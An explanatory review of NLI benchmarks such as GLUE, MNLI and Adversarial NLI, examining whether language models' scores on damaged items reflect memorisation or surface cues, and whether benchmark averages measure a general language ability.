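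Golchin and Surdeanu also tested the method on a model they had deliberately contaminated. After they trained GPT-3.5 on some RTE items, it completed a premise about Jupiter's small moons with the exact hypothesis, "Jupiter has twelve moons." The original GPT-3.5 had written a long paraphrase of the premise.

The problem also affects newer benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, across 20 benchmarks. Some of the models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for those items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

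### What eight large models keep without nouns

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether memorisation explains why models do well on damaged items. They used eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders, with items from GLUE and Adversarial NLI. They ran four of the large models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and used the other four through a cloud service. Of the large models, only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering.

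The table shows each system's accuracy on intact items and its retention, which is the percentage of its above-chance score that remains after all nouns are removed. The Adversarial NLI figures are averages over the benchmark's three rounds.

| System | Intact: MNLI / Adversarial NLI | Retention: MNLI | Retention: RTE | Retention: Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 / 56.1 | 72 | 19 | 24 |
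| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 / 75.2 | 63 | 40 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 / 61.6 | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 / 51.4 | 68 | 40 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 / 55.6 | 47 | 29 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 / 71.4 | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 / 57.7 | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 / 63.6 | 36 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 / 77.9 | 43 | 34 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all keep 36 to 72 per cent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 per cent on Adversarial NLI. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the larger scores 10 points higher on intact Adversarial NLI items, but they keep 70 and 68 per cent on MNLI.

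Showing the models how to handle damaged text didn't help either. With five solved examples in its prompt, OLMo 3 32B kept 72 per cent on MNLI whether or not those examples had nouns. Fine-tuning on damaged examples, by contrast, had helped RoBERTa adapt.

The contrast between the two datasets is consistent with MNLI's cues remaining after nouns are removed, but it isn't enough to show this, because Adversarial NLI's longer premises also lose more nouns.

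### Correcting for a favourite answer

A model that can't interpret a damaged item may fall back on one answer. When nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96 per cent of MNLI items, compared with 63 per cent when the text was intact. When a model does this, its accuracy falls towards 33 per cent, even if its probabilities still differ between items in an informative way.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by centring the scores. For each kind of damage, they calculated a model's average score for each answer over all items, and subtracted it before picking the highest:

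predicted answer = the y with the largest value of s(x, y) − s̄(y)

Here s(x, y) is the model's score for answer y on item x, and s̄(y) is its average score for that answer. They used log probabilities, but plain probabilities are easier to follow. Suppose a model gives "neutral" an average of 0.70, "entailment" 0.20 and "contradiction" 0.10. On one item it gives them 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, so the raw answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages leaves −0.10, −0.05 and +0.15, so the centred answer is "contradiction", the label whose score on this item is furthest above its average.

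Centring makes a large difference to the measured loss. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same label for 87 per cent of MNLI items. It kept 22 per cent of its above-chance score by raw accuracy and 49 per cent after centring. Centring also reduced GPT-4o's loss from 28.2 points to 20.9.

Centred scores measure how much information about the items a model retains. They are less useful for predicting the result of asking a single question, because calculating them requires the model's scores on the whole test set. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't return scores, so their figures are raw accuracy, which probably understates what they retain. Mistral's 36 per cent is the lowest MNLI figure in the table, and the next lowest among the systems that answer directly is 47 per cent.

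### Signs of memory

If memorisation explains why models do well on damaged MNLI items, they should do best on the texts that appeared most often in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with three indicators of contamination.

The first is masked-word guessing, in which the model fills in a hidden word. Qwen guessed 56.3 per cent of the hidden words in MNLI exactly. Some of these correct guesses may not reflect memory, because many of the hidden words also occurred in the other sentence of the pair, where Qwen could copy them. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, its success rate fell to 29.0 per cent.

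They also used a likelihood score called Min-K%++, which is based on the tokens the model found least likely. Text from the model's training data should be more probable under the model and get a higher score. Finally, they counted 13-grams in the public training data of OLMo 2, because no index for OLMo 3 existed yet. The table compares these indicators with how much of its performance OLMo 3 32B kept when nouns were removed.

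| | MNLI | Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words guessed by Qwen, per cent | 29.0 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 26.6 |
| Likelihood score, OLMo 3 32B | −1.88 | −1.07 | −1.03 | −1.49 |
| Premises found in OLMo 2's data, per cent | 21 | 72 | 71 | 34 |
| Long hypotheses found | 18 of 448 | 10 of 273 | 5 of 218 | 3 of 228 |
| Retention without nouns, OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 23 | 19 | 17 |

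OLMo had probably read far more of the premises in Adversarial NLI, many of which come from Wikipedia, yet it kept much less of its score on that dataset. Familiar premises did not help within each dataset either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 differences had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, where about four would be expected by chance, and the 7 went in both directions.

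This is good evidence that familiarity with the source text doesn't explain the results. It is weaker evidence about memory of the items themselves, because a premise alone doesn't determine which of its three hypotheses is in the test or what the label is. The researchers found too few hypotheses in the data to repeat the comparison for them. Their search would also have missed paraphrased or reformatted copies of MNLI.

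RoBERTa's result is another reason to doubt the memory explanation. It keeps as much of its MNLI score as any of the large models. It learned the task from MNLI's training items, which don't include the development items it was tested on.

### Hypotheses that give the label away

If cues explain the results, damaging the text should reduce accuracy less on items whose hypothesis gives away the label, unless the damage removes the cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to divide the MNLI items into easy and hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done.

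OLMo 3 32B's score fell less on easy items than on hard ones when part of the input was removed or scrambled. The difference was 7.5 points without nouns, 10.2 points with the words in random order and 18.1 points without the premise. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern, though Qwen's difference without nouns was only 2.0 points. But when only nouns and verbs were kept, all three models' scores fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words, including negation words, which are among MNLI's strongest cues.

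Most of the other models did not behave this way on MNLI. Muse Glimmer did so for only two kinds of damage. Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference, DeepSeek showed a difference only without the premise, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when the nouns were removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave the reason open. They tested most of these models on only 2,000 MNLI items and Grok on 400, and the models may use cues that a simple classifier can't find. They also can't rule out that these models memorised MNLI.

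Removing the premise is the most direct test of whether a model uses cues in the hypothesis, because the model then cannot infer anything from the premise. Without the premise, OLMo 3 32B kept 39 per cent of its above-chance MNLI score, equivalent to an accuracy of roughly 55 per cent. A prompted model can therefore get about as much from the hypothesis as the classifier that Gururangan and colleagues built to predict labels from the hypothesis alone.

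Knowledge can have the same effect as a cue, however. Without premises, GPT-4o kept 26 per cent of its score on MNLI but 37 per cent on Adversarial NLI, perhaps because it knew whether some of the hypotheses were true. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clearer case in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. The wording of its yes/no questions reveals little about the answers, since a classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the most common answer. Yet five language models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they knew the biology.

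### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. For premises, they took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any that shared a 13-gram with OLMo 2's training data. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote hypotheses for each premise in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's original instructions and were given examples from its training data. For the cue-free style, the instructions told them to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

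Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only unflagged pairs for which every volunteer chose that label. This left 168 MNLI-style items and 148 meant to be cue-free, plus 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles. The simple classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 65.5 per cent of the MNLI-style items right and 41.9 per cent of those meant to be cue-free, so the instructions removed most but not all of the cues.

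Each cell gives the MNLI-style figure first and the cue-free figure second.

| Model | Intact, accuracy | No nouns, retention | Only nouns and verbs, retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
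| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | Not tested |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other style, and about as much as on MNLI itself. None of the models could have read these items before, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the MNLI results. Premise length isn't needed either, because the writers used the same premises for both styles. When only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other style.

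With so few items, the difference between the two styles has a standard error of roughly eight points for a single model. Qwen's 25-point gap without nouns is therefore clear, but DeepSeek's 4-point gap could easily be chance. The agreement among the eight models is some evidence, but weaker than eight separate experiments would provide, because all the models answered the same items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models rely on shortcuts. The new items are strong evidence against memorisation, but a careful reader might show the same pattern of results. Suppose the premise is "The council approved the bridge". One contradiction is "The council did not approve the bridge", and another, without negation, is "The council approved the tunnel". If the nouns are removed, only the first still conflicts with the premise. If only nouns and verbs remain, the first loses its "not"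 and no longer conflicts, while the second still mentions a tunnel instead of a bridge. People did not take the test with words removed, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from ordinary reading.

The name "function words" is also too narrow, because the second kind of damage removes adverbs and adjectives too. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B kept 38 per cent with only nouns and verbs. It kept 59 per cent when adverbs, including "not" and "never", were left in as well, and 55 per cent when adjectives were left in instead of adverbs. Adjectives are not among the well-known cues to contradiction, yet they helped almost as much as adverbs.

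Every model answered 93 to 98 per cent of the intact, cue-free items correctly. The models can therefore draw these inferences without the usual cues, even if cues also help them on damaged text. A model can often answer an intact MNLI item either from cues or by inference, so a correct answer doesn't show which method it used.

These are probably easy items, though. The selection removed every pair on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. Most of the items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. Language models also wrote the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses, without premises, did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI. Language models therefore share writing habits, and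 their hypotheses may be easier for the models under test than human-written ones.

### Models that reason before answering

Grok 4.7 is the only system in the study that kept about as much on Adversarial NLI (38 per cent) as on MNLI (43 per cent), and the only one that scored higher on intact Adversarial NLI than on intact MNLI. Disputed labels may have lowered its MNLI score, since people disagree on many of the MNLI items that strong models miss. Its results are based on raw accuracy on 400 items per task, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

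Grok may be working out what the missing words were, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't report its reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found something similar with multiple-choice questions in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). They hid the question and showed 12 language models only the possible answers. GPT-5 still chose correctly 55.7 per cent of the time on a set of school science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

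They then read 180 of the models' written chains of reasoning. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When a model guessed at the question and chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it chose a wrong answer.

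A high score on incomplete items can therefore require considerable skill, although not necessarily the skill the test is meant to measure. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that the reasoning usually fitted the answer and mentioned cues they had planted, but they treat it as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the questions were in the models' training data, although none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

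### Irrelevant text and combined cues

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added true but irrelevant statements containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to MNLI hypotheses. These additions should not change the answers, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 per cent. Asking it to reason step by step, with solved examples, raised its accuracy to 67.3 per cent.

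The negation is probably not the only reason for the fall. GPT-4's score also dropped to 67.4 per cent when phrases such as "red is red" were added five times, so strange text can lower the score even without a negation word. The altered hypothesis also makes a claim that the premise never mentions, and a strict reader might label the pair neutral. GPT-4 was right on every HANS item where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, so it was not simply relying on BERT's best-known shortcut.

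*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) looked for cues in ordinary MNLI items. It selected 3,000 items in which the two sentences were very similar, with equal numbers of each label. GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" to 40.7 per cent of them, although 33.3 per cent had that label. When the two sentences were dissimilar, it answered "neutral" 44.0 per cent of the time. Similarity therefore seems to sway the model, but the effect is much smaller than in the encoders that answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS.

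They also built items that combine several cues to entailment. On items with three such cues, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7 per cent when it answered directly and 87.9 when it reasoned first. On items with five, reasoning raised its score only from 55.8 to 57.1. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the five-cue items from 61.1 to 63.4.

The five-cue scores are hard to interpret because many of the items depend on a pronoun. For example, the premise might be that Morgan is a plumber and builds furniture, and the hypothesis that "he" might build furniture. If the premise does not give Morgan's gender, the official label is neutral, because Morgan could be a woman. Many readers would assume that "he" is Morgan and answer "entailment". A third of the items are neutral, so anyone who always made that assumption could score at most 67 per cent. Sun and colleagues report no human score for comparison.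 But the pronoun can't explain the models' many mistakes on contradictions.

### A word-overlap rule in JustLogic

New program-generated benchmarks can also contain cues. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests deduction by asking a model to read a paragraph of premises and decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. This is close to NLI, but random facts fill the logical structure, so world knowledge is of little use. Given only the statement, GPT-4 scored 33.7 per cent, which is chance.

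That check missed a cue that depends on both the paragraph and the statement. A true or false statement always repeats or denies a claim from the paragraph, while an uncertain one makes a claim that isn't there. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers "uncertain" if the claim is absent and otherwise uses the negation wording to choose between true and false. The rule got 71.8 per cent right from the text alone and 79.6 per cent with access to the program's symbols, which beat seven of the ten models they tested.

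They then scored the models again on only the items that the stronger version of the rule gets wrong.

| | All items | Items the rule gets wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 83.2 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 66.2 | −14.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9 | 68.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 55.1 | −10.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 49.1 | −15.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8 | 55.1 | −2.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cue raised weaker models' scores considerably and the strongest model's score very little. The trend has exceptions. Llama3-8B, one of the weakest models, lost only 2.7 points, and o1 lost 4.4, though it answered only 70 items in total.

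Answer bias may account for part of the trend. Based on the rule's published accuracy on each label, about nine in ten of the items it gets wrong are labelled true or false. Llama3-70B answered "uncertain" to 56.3 per cent of all items, although only 34.9 per cent had that label, so it would do worse on the items the rule gets wrong even if it never compared words. Its accuracy on all true and false items was 47.6 per cent, slightly below the 49.1 per cent it scored where the rule fails. Noticing that the premises never mention a claim is also a good reason to answer "uncertain". Whatever the cause, the overall score understated the gap between the models in proving or refuting a statement. GPT-5.5 led Llama3-70B by 24 points on the full test and by 37 on the true and false items.

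## Whether the average reflects a general ability

Even if a model earned all its GLUE points by reading the sentences properly, without help from surface cues, its score would show only that it can label nine kinds of short English text. People usually took the score to show more. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that they had designed GLUE as a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding".

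When one model outscores another on GLUE, one might conclude that

- it is better at these datasets,
- it is better at the same tasks on other data, or
- it is better at language.

Apart from the effects of chance and wrong labels, the scores show how well a model does on the GLUE datasets. Showing that it also does well on other data requires tests on other data, although many researchers take this for granted. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* notes that people expect a model that does well on one dataset for a task to do well on others, but that new methods often don't. It is even harder to show that the scores reflect language ability, because nobody can measure that ability directly and compare the scores with it.

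### Evidence that a test measures what it should

Social scientists have the same problem when they test for intelligence or a personality trait. They call such quantities constructs, meaning that no one can measure them directly (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test's scores are evidence for claims about the construct.

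A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. It has predictive validity if its scores predict how well the test-taker will do later, outside the test.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, 35.2 per cent compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. By these standards GLUE was not especially careless. It came with a diagnostic set and a check for hypothesis cues, and a human baseline followed within a year. But the reviewers also ask benchmark builders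 to define precisely what they want to measure and to be careful about reusing old datasets. GLUE's builders reused old datasets and never defined language understanding precisely enough to check whether nine tasks cover it.

### What the nine tasks leave out

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that GLUE's tasks don't cover general ability. They compare GLUE to a museum in a Sesame Street story that is supposed to contain everything in the world but has rooms like the Carrot Room. They argue that a real test of general ability would use tasks chosen systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves, whereas GLUE's builders took datasets that were available and that colleagues found interesting.

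GLUE tests almost nothing from pragmatics, the study of how people convey more than their words literally mean. It covers only English, and its tasks involve only labelling short texts. Its average also mixes knowledge of grammar, which is fairly self-contained and carries over between kinds of text, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended.

Raji and colleagues get some details of this criticism wrong. They write that GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals, but the team chose SuperGLUE's tasks that way, not GLUE's. They also write that GLUE neglects negation, which the diagnostic set does test, although that set doesn't count towards the average. Neither mistake affects their main point, that these nine tasks are clearly not a survey of what people do with language.

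GLUE's average could still be informative despite the benchmark's poor coverage. A 40-word vocabulary test leaves out nearly all of English, but it can be a good guide to how many words someone knows if people who know those words tend to know many others. Whether models' skills are correlated in this way is an empirical question. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model generalises across the tasks it includes.

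### The same tasks on other data

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models in the usual way on every GLUE task except WNLI, eight in all, then tested them on other datasets with the same kinds of labels. They also hired people with English degrees or English-speaking doctorates to label 1,000 items from each new dataset after seeing instructions and a few GLUE examples. The table gives scores for the smallest GPT-2, the smaller BERT and the larger ELECTRA, which did best overall.

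| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-2 | BERT | ELECTRA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart | 82.5 | 89.4 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 69.7 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| QNLI | Questions about news articles | 76.4 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| RTE | SciTail, HANS | 60.6 | 59.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 58.9 | 61.8 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
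| QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 64.8 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| STS-B | SICK | 66.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| CoLA | A new grammar test | 10.2 | 17.7 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
| Average | | 61.2 | 64.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Average on GLUE itself | | 79.3 | 82.1 | 89.2 | 85.9 |

ELECTRA scored higher than people on GLUE but lower on the new data. Its average fell by 14.6 points, while the human average fell by about 6. The human average for GLUE comes from Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers on these eight tasks. Yang and colleagues measure the human drop from 87.1, but that figure includes WNLI. The comparison is rough with either figure, because different people took the two tests, and Yang and colleagues describe the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP as provisional.

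Nearly half of ELECTRA's deficit on the new data comes from CoLA. On reviews, the closest match to the training data, ELECTRA did better than people. Part of the drop on other tasks has little to do with lost skill. Quora and MRPC have different standards for calling two texts the same, so a model that learned one standard perfectly would lose points under the other. Half of the items in HANS, which makes up part of the RTE test, were written to defeat a shortcut.

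The order of the models changed much less than their scores. Across the 19 models Yang and colleagues list, the rank correlation between average scores on GLUE and on the new data is 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. From the weakest model to the strongest, the GLUE average rises by 9.9 points and the average on the new data by 13.5. If the better models had gained only by learning the quirks of GLUE's datasets, we wouldn't expect them to gain more on the new data than on GLUE. The new data left more room for improvement, which may explain why the gain there was larger, but it doesn't explain why the models gained there at all.

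Small differences in GLUE average do not reliably predict performance on the new data. The smallest T5 has a GLUE average of 80.4 and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has 80.2, but T5 scored 3.5 points higher on the new data. T5 also scored higher there than the smaller BERT, despite a lower GLUE average. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MRPC alone tended to do worse on the other paraphrase datasets.

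A large lead on GLUE is therefore good evidence that a model will also do better than others at most of the same tasks on other data, though it is poor evidence of how well the model will do. A lead of a point or two is weak evidence even of which model will do better.

### Whether scores on different tasks go together

If a general ability lies behind GLUE scores, a model that improves on one task should tend to improve on the others. BERT fits this pattern. It beat the GLUE team's best baseline on every task except WNLI, by margins from 4.5 points on SST-2 to 26.9 on CoLA. All of these gains came from fine-tuning the same pretrained model, so a separate trick for each dataset is unlikely to explain them. But the experiments with shuffled pretraining text suggest that the shared ability may largely be knowledge of which words occur together.

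Factor analysis is a way to look for such common causes in a table of scores. In its simplest form, a model's score on a task is

score = λ × f + e

Here f is the model's level on a hidden factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on that factor, and e is everything specific to the task. If the scores are standardised and two tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 share only this factor, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations, and adds more factors if one factor can't reproduce those correlations well.

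In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, none of them from GLUE. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so models that did well on one task tended to do well on others. But one factor was not enough, so they settled on three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Together, these accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores.

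The grammar test BLiMP had a loading of 0.80 on the language modelling factor and only 0.03 on the comprehension factor. The IMDb reviews had a loading of 0.84 on the comprehension factor. CoLA resembles BLiMP and SST-2 resembles IMDb, so the GLUE average may well combine abilities that vary separately between models.

The language-modelling factor might instead reflect the method of scoring, because all four tasks with high loadings on it use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, while most of the others use its answers. Models trained to follow instructions did worse on this factor and, if anything, better on the other two, as one would expect if that training distorts a model's probabilities without harming its grammar. The data were also thin, since many of the 29 models were different sizes or versions of the same few systems, and Burnell and colleagues call the fit "somewhat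 poor".

A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed with those from knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. For a subset of benchmarks, the study also estimated how much of the agreement came from testing the same concept and how much from using the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another model. Sharing a format contributed about twice as much as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

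These results are a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning and knowledge separately. They fit better with a general ability, since a single underlying quality would make all the rankings agree. But that quality might just be model size or better training. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate a general dimension of this kind from the specific concepts.

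A high correlation between two tasks may not mean that they test the same ability. *DUMB* (2023), which introduces a Dutch benchmark in the style of GLUE, uses correlations between tasks as a sanity check and reports one of 0.93 between labelling parts of speech and detecting abusive language, which have no obvious skill in common. Across the benchmark, the correlations depended more on how similar the tasks' training sets were in size than on how similar the tasks were.

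If better models are also better at picking up shortcut cues, scores will rise together on datasets with similar cues, such as SNLI and MNLI. This would look like evidence of a general ability even if the shared cues caused it.

### Grammar comes early and the rest comes late

If GLUE-style tasks and grammar tests measured the same thing, scores on both should start to improve at about the same amount of pretraining data. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words.

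Most of the improvement on BLiMP came as the training data grew from 1 million to 100 million words. At 100 million, the models scored within 9 points of people, and the remaining 29.9 billion words added only 6 points. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers to read features such as parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' vectors. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

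Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on five SuperGLUE tasks, including RTE, which is in GLUE too. On most of these tasks, scores rose fastest after 1 billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. They conclude that some of the skills such tasks need take billions of words to learn, and that knowledge other than grammar probably drove most of the recent gains.

This seems broadly right, though the experiment changed more than the amount of text. The smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books, while the 30-billion-word model was also trained on news and web pages. RTE's sentences come partly from news, so some of the late improvement may be due to more suitable text. Fine-tuning on small datasets is also less reliable than comparing two probabilities, so weak models might appear to improve later than they really do.

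If the result holds for GLUE more widely, the meaning of a gain depends on how much text the models were trained on. A higher score could reflect better grammar when both models were trained on a few million words, but it more likely reflects knowledge of the world, or better use of it, when they were trained on billions. Grammar and world knowledge are both parts of language understanding in a broad sense, but they are hardly one ability.

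### What individual items can reveal

Averages treat every item alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates the properties of each item from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, use a version in which the probability of a right answer is

p = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

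θ is the model's ability and β the item's difficulty. The discrimination α is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. Take an NLI item with three labels, so that γ is 1/3, and let α be 2 and β be 0. Models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would have a 67, 92, 99 and 99.8 per cent chance of getting it right. The item is useful for telling the two weakest models apart and nearly useless for the two strongest.

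Vania and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers of 18 encoders, each at five stages of training, on 29 datasets. They measured how steeply each item's curve was still rising at the ability of the best encoder. The curves for MNLI were among the flattest. Many of its items are easy but separate weak models from strong ones well. This fits the results on new data, where only large differences in GLUE scores were informative.

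The formula gives each model a single θ for all 29 datasets, so Vania and colleagues assumed a general ability rather than testing for one. Desai and colleagues did test for one. They fitted pairs of benchmarks once with a shared ability and once with separate abilities, then compared how well each version predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference, since separate abilities improved the score by 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other penalised refusing harmless ones.

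In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a tool that estimates several abilities for each language model and how strongly each benchmark question depends on each ability. Ai2 used it to analyse 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis produced two main dimensions without using information about what each benchmark was supposed to test. Ai2 identifies these dimensions as safety and general reasoning.

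Scores on some benchmarks depended on something other than what the benchmarks were meant to test. Scores on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. In one BBQ question, a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any prejudice about age can matter. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BBQ's accuracy score using different models and methods. Scores on WildJailbreak's harmful requests followed safety, but scores on its harmless requests followed general reasoning, so the benchmark mixes the two.

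GLUE was not among the 16 benchmarks, but it needs this kind of analysis. The same method could examine whether MNLI's easy and hard items depend on the same ability, or whether CoLA belongs with the inference tasks. But the method has limits. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite and six tested reasoning, so it is unsurprising that it found these dimensions. It also relies only on differences between models, so if every model used negation as a cue to the same extent, the results would not show it.

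### Useful benchmarks and bad inferences

Critics of GLUE have to explain how a flawed test could accompany so much progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt has written a new book on benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints, including that models exploit artefacts and that scores don't carry over to the real world, but argues that the ranking of models does carry over.

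The evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the well-known models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues' results for GLUE look similar, with large falls in the scores but few changes in the ranking.

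Hardt is more doubtful about benchmarks that combine many tasks, because the more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant choices. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) similarly warns that the selection of tasks can favour some types of model over others. Yang and colleagues' data support this. ELECTRA leads the larger T5 by 1.8 points on the new data, but without CoLA and QQP, T5 leads by 0.3. On GLUE itself, the small model ALBERT has a higher average score than the smaller XLNet but a worse average rank across the tasks.

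Hardt also worries that some language models were trained on more material resembling a given test than others were. The remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. Encoders have always been evaluated on GLUE this way, so their scores are in this respect fairer to compare than those of prompted models.

This contradicts Raji and colleagues less than it seems to. A ranking can help researchers choose the better of two methods even if both models rely partly on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the top model understands language. When Microsoft announced in 2021 that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, it wrote that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues object to inferences of this kind, which Hardt's argument doesn't support.

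Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to the opposite inference, that a system which fails one test lacks ability in general. Bowman has an interest in the matter, having helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, but the examples are convincing. In 2017, researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to a reading test cut the best systems' scores to as low as 39. People were still citing this as a flaw of current models after XLNet had scored 69 on the same items. Of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. On the Winograd puzzles in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa had already reached 96 per cent.

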